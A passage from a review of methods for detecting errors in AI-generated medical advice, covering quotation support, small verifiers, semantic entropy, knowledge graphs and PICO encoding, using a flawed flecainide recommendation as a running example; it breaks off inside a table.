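Most of the larger models rarely misquoted, but their quotations were too short to support the whole claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the drug, the dose and the benefit, but not the starting week.

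Across all fourteen models, 3,145 claims had a genuine quotation that didn't fully support them. In 87% of these, the claim added a detail that the quotation lacked. Another 9% overstated the strength of a recommendation, and 4% applied a recommendation to more patients than the guideline did. Only 12 claims presented an association as a cause. Of the 7,049 claims with quotations, 2 contradicted the quotation outright.

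The last column of the table suggests that Claude Opus 5 mostly had a basis for its claims but quoted too little of it. Its sentences were also longer than GPT-5.4's, which made them harder to support in full, but it scored lower even on sentences of similar length. Most models improved when the researchers told them that quotations must support every point, though a gap remained.

Given these results, any checker needs a rule for partial support. Of the claims that Claude Opus 5 backed with a genuine quotation, 37.8% were fully supported and 99.7% were at least partly supported. A checker with a single "supported" label could report either figure. Counting partial support would let the flecainide advice through, since the passage about suppression supports half of the sentence. Requiring full support would flag the aspirin advice because the quotation doesn't mention the week, which the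 guideline may well state elsewhere.

The judge seems reasonably reliable. On 70 claims, its agreement with two of the researchers (Cohen's kappa of 0.86 and 0.81) was similar to their agreement with each other (0.85). The conditions were favourable, though, because every question came from the guidelines and so had an answer there. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fully supported claim can still be clinically wrong, for instance if the guideline is out of date.

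### Small verifiers against large ones

Checking every claim in every answer with a large commercial model would be expensive. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents two verifiers that are cheap to run because they have only three billion parameters each. They were trained on 1.5 million pairs of a claim and a PubMed article. GPT-4o-mini wrote the claims, and a panel of language models voted on the verdicts. The verifiers rate each pair from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement) and explain the rating.

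The researchers tested the verifiers on 14,274 pairs from five existing medical datasets. The two versions of Med-V1 averaged 72.8% and 73.2% accuracy. Much larger models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, scored between 71.7% and 73.6%, while the small models that Med-V1 was built from scored only about 51%. Size therefore made little difference once a small model had been trained for the task.

Part of the reason may be that the test can't separate good verifiers from better ones. Two annotators reviewed 100 mistakes by each version and decided that 68 of one version's and 71 of the other's weren't really the model's fault. Usually the model's verdict was also defensible, and sometimes the claim was badly written. Partial support caused trouble here too, as when a claim listed four treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder but the article covered only two. Med-V1 chose "partial agreement",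 which the scoring counts as support, but the answer key had "not enough information".

Of the 61 genuine mistakes, 42 were reasoning failures. In a typical case, the model read the evidence correctly and then gave a verdict that contradicted its explanation. The annotators reviewed equal numbers of mistakes from each dataset, so this proportion can't be generalized to the whole test.

Jin and colleagues also ran Med-V1 on about 57,000 statements in published clinical guidelines, comparing each with the article it cited. The verifier flagged about 5% as contradicting their source. Two annotators checked 100 of the flagged statements and found that 32 did misrepresent the article, including 17 about whether a treatment works. One guideline stated that exercise before knee replacement improved physical function twelve weeks after surgery, but the cited trial had found no lasting benefit. The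 other 68 flags included poorly extracted statements, errors by the model, and cases where the abstract alone didn't give enough information to judge the statement. About two false alarms for every real error may be acceptable when experts audit a guideline, but a doctor checking one answer between patients would probably soon start ignoring the flags.

Med-V1 doesn't assess the quality of a study or whether its results apply to other patients. It would treat a small observational study that favours flecainide the same way as CAST.

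### When the verifier gets the wrong passage

Many tests of medical verifiers supply the passage needed to judge the claim. In *MEDFABRIC*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that this hides how hard it is to spot a small error. They had GPT-4o rewrite medical answers written by people, then make a second version of each with one small factual change, usually a single word. In one pair, the correct answer reports higher mortality in patients "with" head injuries, and the false one changes "with" to "without". The benchmark contains 646 such pairs. Since GPT-4o wrote both versions, a detector can't identify the false one just by recognising machine-written text.

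The results use F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for true answers and the F1 for false ones. In this benchmark, guessing at random gives about 50%, and giving every answer the same label gives 33.3%.

With the correct passage, the best score was 91%. Without a passage, GPT-4o scored 60.2% and the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 57.4%. Both models did worse with a deliberately wrong passage than with none, and scores fell as low as about 35%. Newer models have since replaced both and would probably know more of the answers without a passage.

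Kwok and colleagues conclude that whether the evidence is correct matters more than how subtle the error is. This is mostly convincing, but correct evidence wasn't always enough. A standard entailment model scored only 56.6% with the right passage, so the verifier also needs to be good at judging whether a passage supports a claim.

The drop to 35% may also reflect the choice of labels. The models had to call each answer true or fabricated, with no "undecided" option. An unrelated passage supports neither version of an answer, so a model that relies on it might reasonably label both as fabricated. A model that did this every time would score 33.3%, close to the observed 35%. A verifier that could abstain might have done much better.

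The researchers tried a simple form of abstention, sending cases to a human when the question and the passage had little word overlap. On a mix of half correct and half wrong passages, macro F1 on the remaining cases rose from 61.0% to 74.2%. But the wrong passages were easy to recognise, with an average similarity to the question of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the correct ones. The passage about flecainide suppressing extra beats would pass this filter because it shares so many words with the question.

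Changes to negations such as "not" or "without" were the hardest to catch. A representative detector caught 58.8% of them, compared with 76.5% of changed numbers and 82.4% of reversed directions, such as "higher" becoming "lower". A detector can spot a wrong number when the passage gives a different one, but changing a negation leaves all the medical terms in place. Dense retrievers have the same weakness, so both the search and the verifier can miss a negation that reverses a result.

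Three annotators with biomedical training also found the task hard. They saw both versions of 120 answers along with a retrieved snippet, and their majority vote scored only 53.3%. The snippet often lacked the fact they needed. After disputed cases were checked against the full documents, 85.8% of the fabrications counted as genuine errors, so some of the remaining difficulty comes from the benchmark. The benchmark also includes only false answers that a model preferred to the true ones, so these scores are lower than they would be for ordinary errors.

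### When the passage itself is false

A verifier can also judge entailment correctly and still approve an absurd claim. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions based on systematic reviews, each with the randomised trials needed to answer it. They replaced the treatment in each question and its trials with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a toxic substance. A trial of a blood pressure drug might become a trial of mustard gas with the same favourable results.

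Nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to classify the outcome with the treatment as higher, lower, the same or uncertain. Without the trials, they chose "uncertain" more often for the fake treatments than for the real ones, but with the trials they answered much the same for both. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers was more than 13 percentage points higher for the fake treatments than for the real ones.

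One model wrote in its reasoning that a SIM card might be a flat, absorbable material, and another simply calculated the result for the "ladder" group. When the treatment was toxic and the prompt included trials, up to 80% of the responses did not indicate that anything was wrong. Adding a warning about implausible evidence made two small models slightly more cautious, but their answers still tended to follow the trials.

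It is debatable whether this is a failure. The questions began with words such as "Given these studies", so a model that followed the studies did what it was asked. Mo and colleagues don't claim that models should always reject strange evidence. A verifier's only job is to follow the passage, and one that relied on what it learned in training instead would have trouble with surprising results. For example, a verifier trained on earlier cardiology texts might have rejected the CAST findings, which were surprising in 1989.

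Treating a supported claim as true is dangerous because the source may be wrong. An outdated handbook can support the flecainide advice, so a person or another part of the checker has to judge separately whether the source is reliable.

The opposite problem is that a model may barely use its evidence. If it learned the same facts in training, its claims will match the passages whether or not it uses them. To test for this, Gonehal, Wen and Novey, in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, gave four models identical prompts about 119 lung cancer cases and changed only the evidence supplied. With the real evidence, the share of claims that were supported differed fairly little between models, from 82% to 93%, but the share of hallucinations that the evidence removed ranged from 34% to 98%. GPT-5.4 mini's share was low because it sensibly declined to answer when it lacked evidence, so a low share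 isn't always bad.

### Asking a model without evidence

The simplest way to check an answer without a search is to ask a model whether it is correct. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 10,000 questions from biomedical research, each with a correct answer and a hallucinated one written by a language model. The detector was given the question and an answer, with or without the passage that the correct answer came from. "Hard" hallucinations are those that fooled all three models used to filter them. The table shows F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

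| Detector | All, no passage | All, with passage | Hard, no passage | Hard, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.877 | 0.625 | 0.811 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.607 | 0.841 | 0.446 | 0.761 |
| Average of four medical models | 0.522 | 0.660 | 0.449 | 0.620 |

Medical training didn't help much, but the passage helped nearly every model. If half of the answers were hallucinated, flagging all of them would score 0.667, and only GPT-4o beat that without a passage. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are little guide to how well current models would do.

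Letting GPT-4o answer "not sure" raised its F1 from 0.737 to 0.795, but it then gave a definite verdict on only 34% of the answers, so a doctor would have to look up the rest.

The benchmark defines hallucination broadly enough to include answers that are true but incomplete. One example asks how penicillin treats strep throat, and the "hallucinated" answer is that penicillin kills bacteria. In a test with a small Qwen model, answers of this type were the hardest to detect, at 54%, compared with 76.6% for invented research. A claim-by-claim checker would approve the penicillin answer, as it would an answer that omits a warning, because the claims it does contain are true.

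Some of the scores may also be too high. Kwok and colleagues, who built their benchmark from this one, found that a simple classifier using only surface features could separate its true and false answers with 80% to 88% accuracy. People had written the true answers and a model had written the false ones, so the classifier could tell them apart without medical knowledge.

### Measuring disagreement between repeated answers

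Another method compares a model's answers to the same question, which can differ because language models choose their words partly at random. The answers should agree if the model has learned the fact well, and will probably vary if it is guessing.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes named the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. They call such errors confabulations, meaning wrong answers that depend on chance.

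To detect them, a program asks the question several times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, so "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one. The program then calculates how spread out the answers are. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the version that needs only the text of the answers:

H = −Σ pₖ × ln(pₖ), where pₖ = answers in group k ÷ all answers

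H is called semantic entropy. It is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more groups. Suppose a program asks a model ten times whether the patient in the example should take flecainide:

| Yes | No | Only if other drugs fail | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.03 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The calculation for the first row is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 1.03. A checker might flag that answer and accept the others. Accepting the answer in the third row would be correct, but accepting the one in the fourth would be a serious mistake.

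Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on general knowledge, biomedical questions and arithmetic, using LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models that are now several generations old. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for asking the model how likely its answer is to be true.

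Grouping the answers also requires judging entailment, and it can fail in the same ways. In one case, the program put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in different groups and treated the model as uncertain. "100 mg twice a day" and "200 mg a day" would be similarly hard to group, since the difference matters for some drugs and not for others.

### Errors that the model repeats

Comparing a model's answers with each other can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. *HalluScan* treats low entropy as a sign of factual grounding, but ten identical, wrong recommendations of flecainide also have zero entropy. A model could easily produce them if it had learned from textbooks that suppressing extra beats protects the heart.

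Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked each question 15 extra times and called an error self-consistent if all the answers meant the same thing. For the four models they tested, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This nearly follows from the definition, because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy. Correct answers sometimes vary a little, so these errors can look more certain than correct answers.

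*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that between 39% and 99% of hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, had no variation in meaning. The probabilities the model gave to individual words still held some information in these cases, but they don't help when the model also gives high probability to the wording of a hallucinated answer.

Larger models don't seem to solve the problem of self-consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer each time. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If this still holds for today's far stronger models, which none of these studies tested, repeated sampling would miss a larger share of their remaining errors.

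A second model can help detect errors that the first one repeats. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. A small classifier trained on a second model's internal activity as it processed the answers improved detection for all four models tested. With Llama 3.1 8B on school science questions, AUROC for self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87. The method may work less well in medicine, because models that learned from the same textbooks could repeat the same outdated claims.

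### Why long answers still need splitting

Sampling works best when an answer makes a single point. If a model writes ten full answers about the patient with extra heartbeats, one may mention dizziness, another the kidneys and a third the need for monitoring. No two answers would entail each other, so semantic entropy would reach its maximum of ln(10) = 2.30 even if all ten recommended flecainide. The model would look uncertain about everything only because it chose different details each time.

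Farquhar and colleagues therefore split long answers into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled new answers to those questions. A cheaper method, which Bouchard and colleagues compared with several others, samples whole answers and checks how many of them entail each claim:

confidence in a claim = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) ÷ m

Here m is the number of new answers, and each p is an entailment model's estimate of the probability that one of them entails the claim. Suppose five new answers all recommend flecainide, but only two mention the precaution about kidney function. If p is 1 for each answer that includes a claim and 0 for each that doesn't, the recommendation scores 5 ÷ 5 = 1 and the precaution scores 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. A checker that removed claims scoring below 0.5 would delete the precaution and keep the dangerous advice.

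Bouchard and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, on biographies and on questions about science and geography. None of the questions asked for medical advice, and newer models have since overtaken all five. The table gives the range of AUROC across the models for the best version of each method.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
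| Compare each claim with whole new answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Turn each claim into a question | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Compare each sentence with whole new answers | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

Splitting answers into claims worked better than splitting them into sentences, and the simplest method for claims did about as well as more elaborate ones that build networks of claims. Five new answers were usually enough. For an answer with 25 claims, the simple method needs about six extra model calls, compared with 176 if the checker turns each claim into a question and samples the answers.

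Still, an AUROC of 0.7 means that a wrong claim looks more certain than a right one about three times in ten. The scores were more useful for trimming an answer. Removing the least certain half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%. The researchers warn that the shortened text sounds more confident but still contains errors, and readers can't see what was removed unless the software shows them.

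A checker also has to choose a threshold, the score at which it flags a claim. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested how well thresholds carry over from one kind of question to another. They set thresholds for 19 methods to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured how far the share actually caught on trivia questions was from that target. With the method of asking Llama 3 8B whether its own answers were true, the average difference was 3.5 percentage points when the threshold was set on other trivia questions, but 25.5 points when it was set on maths problems. For semantic entropy, the difference rose only from 3.5 to 7.3 points.

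Telling the model to answer confidently made many of the methods worse at finding its errors, although those that compare repeated answers were less affected. Typing mistakes in the question had little effect.

Choosing a reliable threshold for medical advice would therefore take a set of medical answers whose errors doctors have already labelled.

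## Checking relations instead of wording

Retrievers and verifiers both have trouble with the passage on how flecainide suppresses extra heartbeats because its wording is so close to the advice. One proposed remedy is to turn each claim into a structured relation and test the relation instead of the sentence. "Flecainide suppresses extra heartbeats" and "flecainide prevents deaths" have the same subject but different relations and objects, so a program that compares them part by part should tell them apart.

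### Three ways to encode the flecainide answer

The simplest structure is a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. A program might turn the flecainide answer into these triples:

- (extra heartbeats after a heart attack, linked to, sudden death)
- (flecainide, suppresses, extra heartbeats)
- (flecainide, sensible choice if kidney function is normal for, this patient)

No triple connects flecainide with survival, and a program could detect this gap. But the last triple omits the heart attack, and the condition about the kidneys is now part of the relation's name, where it probably won't match anything in a database. The word "so" is also missing, as it was after ordinary splitting.

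Doctors often frame clinical questions with PICO, which stands for population, intervention, comparison and outcome. The following table breaks the answer and the CAST trial into these four fields.

| Field | Flecainide answer | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Population | A patient with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, no symptoms and normal kidney function | Heart attack survivors with at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none |
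| Intervention | Flecainide | Encainide or flecainide |
| Comparison | Not stated | Placebo |
| Outcome | Fewer extra heartbeats | Death |

The fault is easy to see here because the populations and drugs match but the outcomes don't. However, PICO has no separate field for the dose, and no field for the link between extra beats and sudden death, which was the reason for the advice.

A causal graph joins causes to effects with arrows. The argument behind the answer would look like this:

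> flecainide → fewer extra heartbeats → fewer sudden deaths

The answer states the first arrow but gives only an association for the second. A checker that requires evidence for every arrow would search for a trial like CAST, but only if the encoder draws the second arrow. An encoder that includes only what the answer states would leave it out. The graph also doesn't show which patients an arrow applies to or how large the effect is, unless someone adds these details.

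### How MedRAGChecker combines text and graph

A knowledge graph is a database of entities joined by named relations, such as drug–treats–disease. *MedRAGChecker* checks claims against one as well as against the text. Its developers, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), point out that a passage reporting a correlation can seem to support a treatment, and that a claim can match its passage but conflict with a known reason to avoid a drug.

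The system first splits an answer into triples, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. Four small verifiers, trained to imitate GPT-4.1, then estimate the probability p that the retrieved passages entail each triple.

Next, the system looks for the claim's subject and object in DRKG, a public graph built to help researchers find new uses for existing drugs. A method called TransE represents every entity and relation in the graph as a vector. It chooses the vectors so that, for a triple in the graph, adding the relation to the subject leads close to the object. The distance that remains shows how badly a triple fits:

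d = |subject + relation − object|

plausibility = 1 ÷ (1 + eᵈ)

The graph score g combines this plausibility with s, the similarity between the claim's wording and the names in the graph:

g = (1 − α) × plausibility + α × s

Finally, the system combines p and g as log-odds. Log-odds are 0 when the probability is 0.5, positive when it is higher and negative when it is lower.

log-odds of support = β × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + (1 − β) × ln(g ÷ (1 − g))

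Ji and colleagues set the weights α and β, both between 0 and 1, using a separate batch of claims. If a claim has no match in the graph, the system uses p alone.

Suppose the verifiers assign fairly high confidence (p = 0.8) to the claim that flecainide is a good treatment after a heart attack, but the triple fits the graph badly (d = 2.5). The other invented values are s = 0.5, α = 0.2 and β = 0.5, and the system accepts claims that score at least 0.5.

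| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 1 ÷ (1 + e^2.5) | 0.076 |
| Graph score | 0.8 × 0.076 + 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.161 |
| Log-odds from the text | ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) | 1.39 |
| Log-odds from the graph | ln(0.161 ÷ 0.839) | −1.65 |
| Combined log-odds | 0.5 × 1.39 + 0.5 × (−1.65) | −0.13 |
| Support | 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.13) | 0.47 |

The graph has turned an accepted claim into a rejected one. But if the claim's wording were closer to the names in the graph (s = 0.9), its support would rise to 0.53 and the system would accept it, even though nothing about the drug had changed. Since a distance can't be negative, plausibility never exceeds 0.5, and only similar wording can lift the graph score above that. Ji and colleagues also tried stretching the graph scores to span 0 to 1. This makes the result less sensitive to β but keeps the scores in the same order, so similar wording still helps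 a claim.

The paper illustrates the method with the claim that doctors recommend aspirin for fever in children with viral infections. Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness, in these children. The text verifier scores the claim 0.93 because the passage mentions that aspirin reduces fever, and the graph's links between aspirin, Reye's syndrome and children lower the score to 0.20. However, the example uses a graph score of −0.70, which the formula can't produce or take as input, so it is better read as an illustration of what the system should do. With the formula, the triple "aspirin treats fever" might well count as plausible, since aspirin does treat fever in adults.

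### What adding the graph achieved

To test whether the graph improved decisions, Ji and colleagues asked people to judge safety-related claims on which the graph had changed the system's decision. Agreement with these judgements was 63.4% for the text verifier alone and 69.8% after adding the graph.

This is a modest gain, and the study doesn't report how many claims it is based on. The two percentages add up to more than 100%, but two different verdicts on one claim can't both be right. The verdict must have stayed the same in at least a third of the cases, perhaps because the graph only moved the support score across the threshold. The annotators also had to judge each claim from the retrieved passages alone. If a passage was outdated and the graph correctly contradicted it, the correction would have counted as a mistake.

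The text verifiers were worst at identifying contradictions. Measured against GPT-4.1's labels, their combined F1 was 95.0% for undecided claims, 52.8% for supported ones and 41.3% for contradicted ones. GPT-4.1's labels aren't dependable either. Either GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o could have trained a checker, which is most needed for open-ended advice to patients. The two models gave the same label to 96.2% of claims in answers to research questions, but to only 32.1% in answers to questions from the forum r/AskDocs.

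The study also compares hallucination rates with and without the graph and treats a lower rate as better. Adding the graph to GPT-4.1's verdicts lowered the share of claims marked as contradicted from 21.8% to 18.6% in answers by the medical model Med-Qwen2-7B, but raised it from 18.1% to 23.0% in answers by another model, Med42. Both versions of the checker were given the same answers, so these figures show only which version marked more claims as contradicted, not which was more accurate.

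Matching a claim to the graph still depends on wording, which the structured approach was supposed to avoid. The system compares names by spelling, without a medical dictionary of synonyms, so it could miss "heart attack" if the graph lists "myocardial infarction". A paraphrase or a negation can also make the matching fail. In a check of 100 matched claims, the subject was correct in 78%, the object in 76% and the relation in 89.2%. At most 76% of the claims can therefore have been correct in all three parts, and only about 53% were if the errors were independent.

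### Graphs that record causes and patients

Much of what a plain triple omits could be stored alongside it. In *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph*, Mumtaz, Noor and Ahmed (2026) built a small graph of heart medicine with 117 entities and 257 relations. Each relation has its own record, which can include the population, the level of evidence and whether the relation is causal or only an association. A record for flecainide could include the finding that the drug increases deaths in heart attack survivors with few or no symptoms, with a randomised trial as the source. A checker could then rank this record above one about the drug's effect on heartbeats.

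The researchers used the graph to generate 80 scenarios in which GPT-5.4 had to choose a treatment. The model was given each scenario four times, each time with different information from the graph, and 313 of the 320 responses could be scored. "Unsupported claims" are causal statements by the model that have no match in the part of the graph it was given, so this measure doesn't apply to responses produced without the graph.

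| Information from the graph | Correct treatment | Causal steps (F1) | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Facts and sources | 87.3% | 57.9% | 25.9% |
| Causal chains | 80.8% | 80.8% | 19.2% |
| Both | 88.6% | 83.8% | 11.4% |

The model chose the correct treatment most often without the graph, partly because of how scenarios with too little evidence for a firm decision were scored. With any of the graphs, the model correctly identified the evidence as insufficient, but its treatment choices in these scenarios all counted as wrong. The figures imply that these were its only errors when it had both kinds of information.

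The improvement in causal steps and unsupported claims is less impressive than it looks, because the scenarios, the information and the answer key all came from the same graph. In the researchers' worked example, the causal information contained the exact chain required by the answer key, so the model only had to copy it. A true statement missing from the graph would have counted as unsupported. Mumtaz and colleagues present the study as a test of their evaluation method and don't claim that graphs improve clinical advice.

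A checker with good records still needs to know which ones share a source. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that existing tests of medical claim checking don't examine whether a system treats several publications from one trial as a single piece of evidence. CAST produced a preliminary report and later articles, so a program that only counted papers would give the trial too much weight.

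A model can also build a causal graph from the papers it finds. *Causal-Enhanced AI Agents for Medical Research Screening* (Ngo and Rahgozar, 2026) reports 95% accuracy for such a system, against 34% for a plain GPT-5 mini. The test had only ten questions, all about exercise and dementia, and the plain model couldn't read the papers. Some questions were about details such as how many weeks a programme lasted, so access to the papers probably explains much of the difference.

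### PICO as a checklist

PICO is easier to apply than a graph because it needs only a program that can fill in four fields, not a database. *FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used it to evaluate 345 plain-language trial summaries written by GPT-4, Llama-2 and Alpaca. Two senior medical students rated how accurately each summary described the four PICO elements and the results, and checked anything the model had added.

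One of GPT-4's summaries said that learning about a risk gene hadn't led people to eat more of the vitamin folate. It omitted that the comparison group had received general advice on healthy eating. Without that detail, readers can't tell what the trial found. Checking the comparison field catches the omission.

In another case, a trial found that morphine injected into arthritic knees relieved pain as well as a steroid did. GPT-4 added that such an injection could help "granny or grandpa". An annotator called this bad advice, although the information was "technically true". The patients, drug and outcome all matched the trial, so the error showed up only under the separate question about added information. The flecainide advice similarly turns a reasonable finding into a recommendation.

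The automatic method that did best on most measures had GPT-4 extract the PICO elements and results before rating a summary. But its ratings of individual summaries agreed only weakly with the students'. Much stronger models are now available and may do better.

Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* that the four PICO fields are too coarse, because a summary can give the wrong dose, misstate when something happened or omit another illness without changing any of them. Whether such errors change a field depends on how much detail it contains. A wrong dose is detectable if the field contains "flecainide, 200 mg twice a day" rather than just "flecainide", but the encoder has to identify the dose as a detail to keep.

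PICO doesn't consistently improve verdicts either. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) tested several ways of prompting models on 1,752 health claims. Without retrieval, Qwen3.5-27B had a macro F1 of 0.450 with plain instructions and 0.417 with PICO instructions and worked examples. The best model the researchers trained for the task used the PICO version but reached only 0.483.

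The results for retrieval are more encouraging. *PICOs-RAG* (2025) rewrites a question into PICO terms before searching. With Baichuan2-13B, an older Chinese model, it reports 84.8% accuracy on one of its two measures, compared with 70.4% when the search used the expanded question without PICO. Leaving out only the comparison field lowered accuracy to 82.6%, so most of the benefit came from the other three fields. Naming the patients, treatment and outcome may help a system find the right study, even if it doesn't help much to judge a claim.

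### What a graph leaves out

A claim can be checked against a graph only if the relevant information has been entered. In Ji and colleagues' tests on consumer health questions from LiveQA, between 30% and 56% of claims had a matching pair of entities in DRKG, depending on which model wrote the answer. A missing entry doesn't show that a claim is false. New trial results are a particular problem, because a graph built before CAST would have linked flecainide to extra heartbeats but not to deaths.

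A model can also drop qualifying conditions when it builds the graph. *Enhancing LLM Generation with Knowledge Hypergraph for Evidence-Based Medicine* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that recommends catheter ablation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue, for intra-atrial reentrant tachycardia, a specific type of fast heartbeat. The extracted triple recommended the procedure for tachycardia in general, which includes a fast heartbeat caused by fever.

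One way to preserve exceptions is to write each finding as a rule that other evidence can override. *PHAX* (2025) proposes rules of the form "people in population P who receive intervention I usually have outcome O". A record that the treatment is unsafe for a subgroup then overrides the rule for those patients. This suits flecainide, which helps some people and endangers others, but someone still has to record the exception.

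Dou and colleagues instead use a hypergraph, in which one link can join any number of entities. Each link carries a short text description of the evidence, so the conditions can stay together. Using the same 41,504 guidelines and drug descriptions for both, they compared it with GraphRAG, which retrieves information from an ordinary graph. The table shows average scores over six medical tests and scores on one test of spotting hallucinations.

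| Method | Average, Qwen2.5-72B | Average, GPT-4o | Hallucinations, Qwen2.5-72B | Hallucinations, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 79.1 | 77.6 | 71.4 | 67.0 |
| Ordinary text retrieval | 79.5 | 77.3 | 71.7 | 66.7 |
| GraphRAG | 76.3 | 74.2 | 70.3 | 67.4 |
| Hypergraph | 82.4 | 79.6 | 72.0 | 67.6 |

GraphRAG scored lower on average than the same model without retrieval. The hypergraph did better, but it improved hallucination detection by only 0.6 points with either model. It also keeps the conditions by storing them as prose, which a model still has to read and interpret.

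### Whether structure removes the difficulty

Checking relations seems to move most of the difficulty to the encoding step. If a program encodes the advice as "flecainide treats extra heartbeats", a graph will probably support it, because the drug does suppress them. If it uses "flecainide improves survival after a heart attack" instead, CAST refutes the claim. To choose between these versions, the program has to detect the unstated causal step, which ordinary checkers already fail to do.

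The strongest evidence that encoding matters comes from hospital records. *CuraView* (Ye, Kong and colleagues, 2026) checks discharge summaries against a graph built from the same patient's records. On 1,103 sentences, some with errors that a model had deliberately inserted, the system caught 90.9% of the sentences that contradicted the records, and 76.5% of those it flagged were real contradictions. When the researchers adapted the graph-building instructions to medicine, the average graph shrank from 240 entities to 58, and its seven separate pieces became one. This change alone raised detection F1 by 43%.

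CuraView's task also suits a graph unusually well, because the patient's records state the facts that a summary should repeat. A system like this could check whether the patient in the flecainide example has no symptoms and normal kidneys, which can't be looked up in any medical library. It couldn't check the advice, because a patient's records don't contain the results of CAST.

Even a carefully designed form can be ambiguous. In two of Mumtaz and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-5.4 recommended the right drug but left the field for contraindications (reasons to avoid a treatment) empty, although the correct entry in the answer key was "pregnancy". The model had probably applied the field to the drug it chose, while the key's entry was the reason for rejecting the alternatives.

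Still, an encoding is short enough for a person to inspect. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), medical experts needed about 20 minutes to assess each claim from start to finish, so an answer with ten claims would take more than three hours. A doctor who saw the PICO table for the flecainide answer might notice within seconds that its outcome is fewer heartbeats, not longer survival. This works only if the program fills in the outcome the answer gives, not the one a good answer would have used.

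## How errors add up across the whole checking process

A checker corrects a false statement only if every step works. The splitter has to keep the error in a claim, the retriever has to find evidence against it, the verifier has to reject it, and the rewriting model has to replace it with something true. If each step succeeded for 90% of errors and the failures were independent, the process would correct about 66% of them (0.9⁴). A mistake at any step can also lead the checker to flag and rewrite a correct statement.

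Researchers often test the steps separately. Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues (2026), in *VerifAI*, scored the retriever of their biomedical search engine on one dataset and its verifier on another. Multiplying these scores doesn't give a reliable figure for the whole system, because the failures aren't independent. For example, a badly split claim is harder to find evidence for and harder to judge. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that splitting a claim helps only when the evidence matches the smaller claims and the verdicts on them are reliable, and can otherwise make the final verdict worse.

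### An audit from first answer to last

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) followed errors through the whole process in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. They used four European Society of Cardiology (ESC) guidelines issued between 2021 and 2025, on valve disease, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular heartbeat), heart muscle disease, and prevention. Of their 160 questions, 100 described a patient and 60 asked for facts such as treatment thresholds. A practising internist reviewed all the questions.

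GPT-5.4 answered each question in six or seven sentences, without seeing the guidelines and with instructions not to hedge. The much cheaper GPT-4.1 mini split the answer into claims and used five guideline passages to label each claim supported, refuted or undecided. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the answer to fix the refuted claims, and GPT-4.1 mini checked it again, for up to three rounds of correction.

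The researchers compared four ways of searching the guidelines and ran everything three times. In each run, GPT-5.4 wrote one answer per question, and all four searches started from that answer. This produced 480 initial answers (160 questions × 3 runs) and 1,920 final ones (160 questions × 4 searches × 3 runs).

These were good conditions for a checker. The collection was small, it contained the guideline text behind every question, and the researchers had compared every table in it with the original by hand.

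### As many false alarms as errors

In the first round, the verifier refuted 606 claims. The researchers compared each one with the guidelines and sorted them into four categories.

| Category | Claims | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
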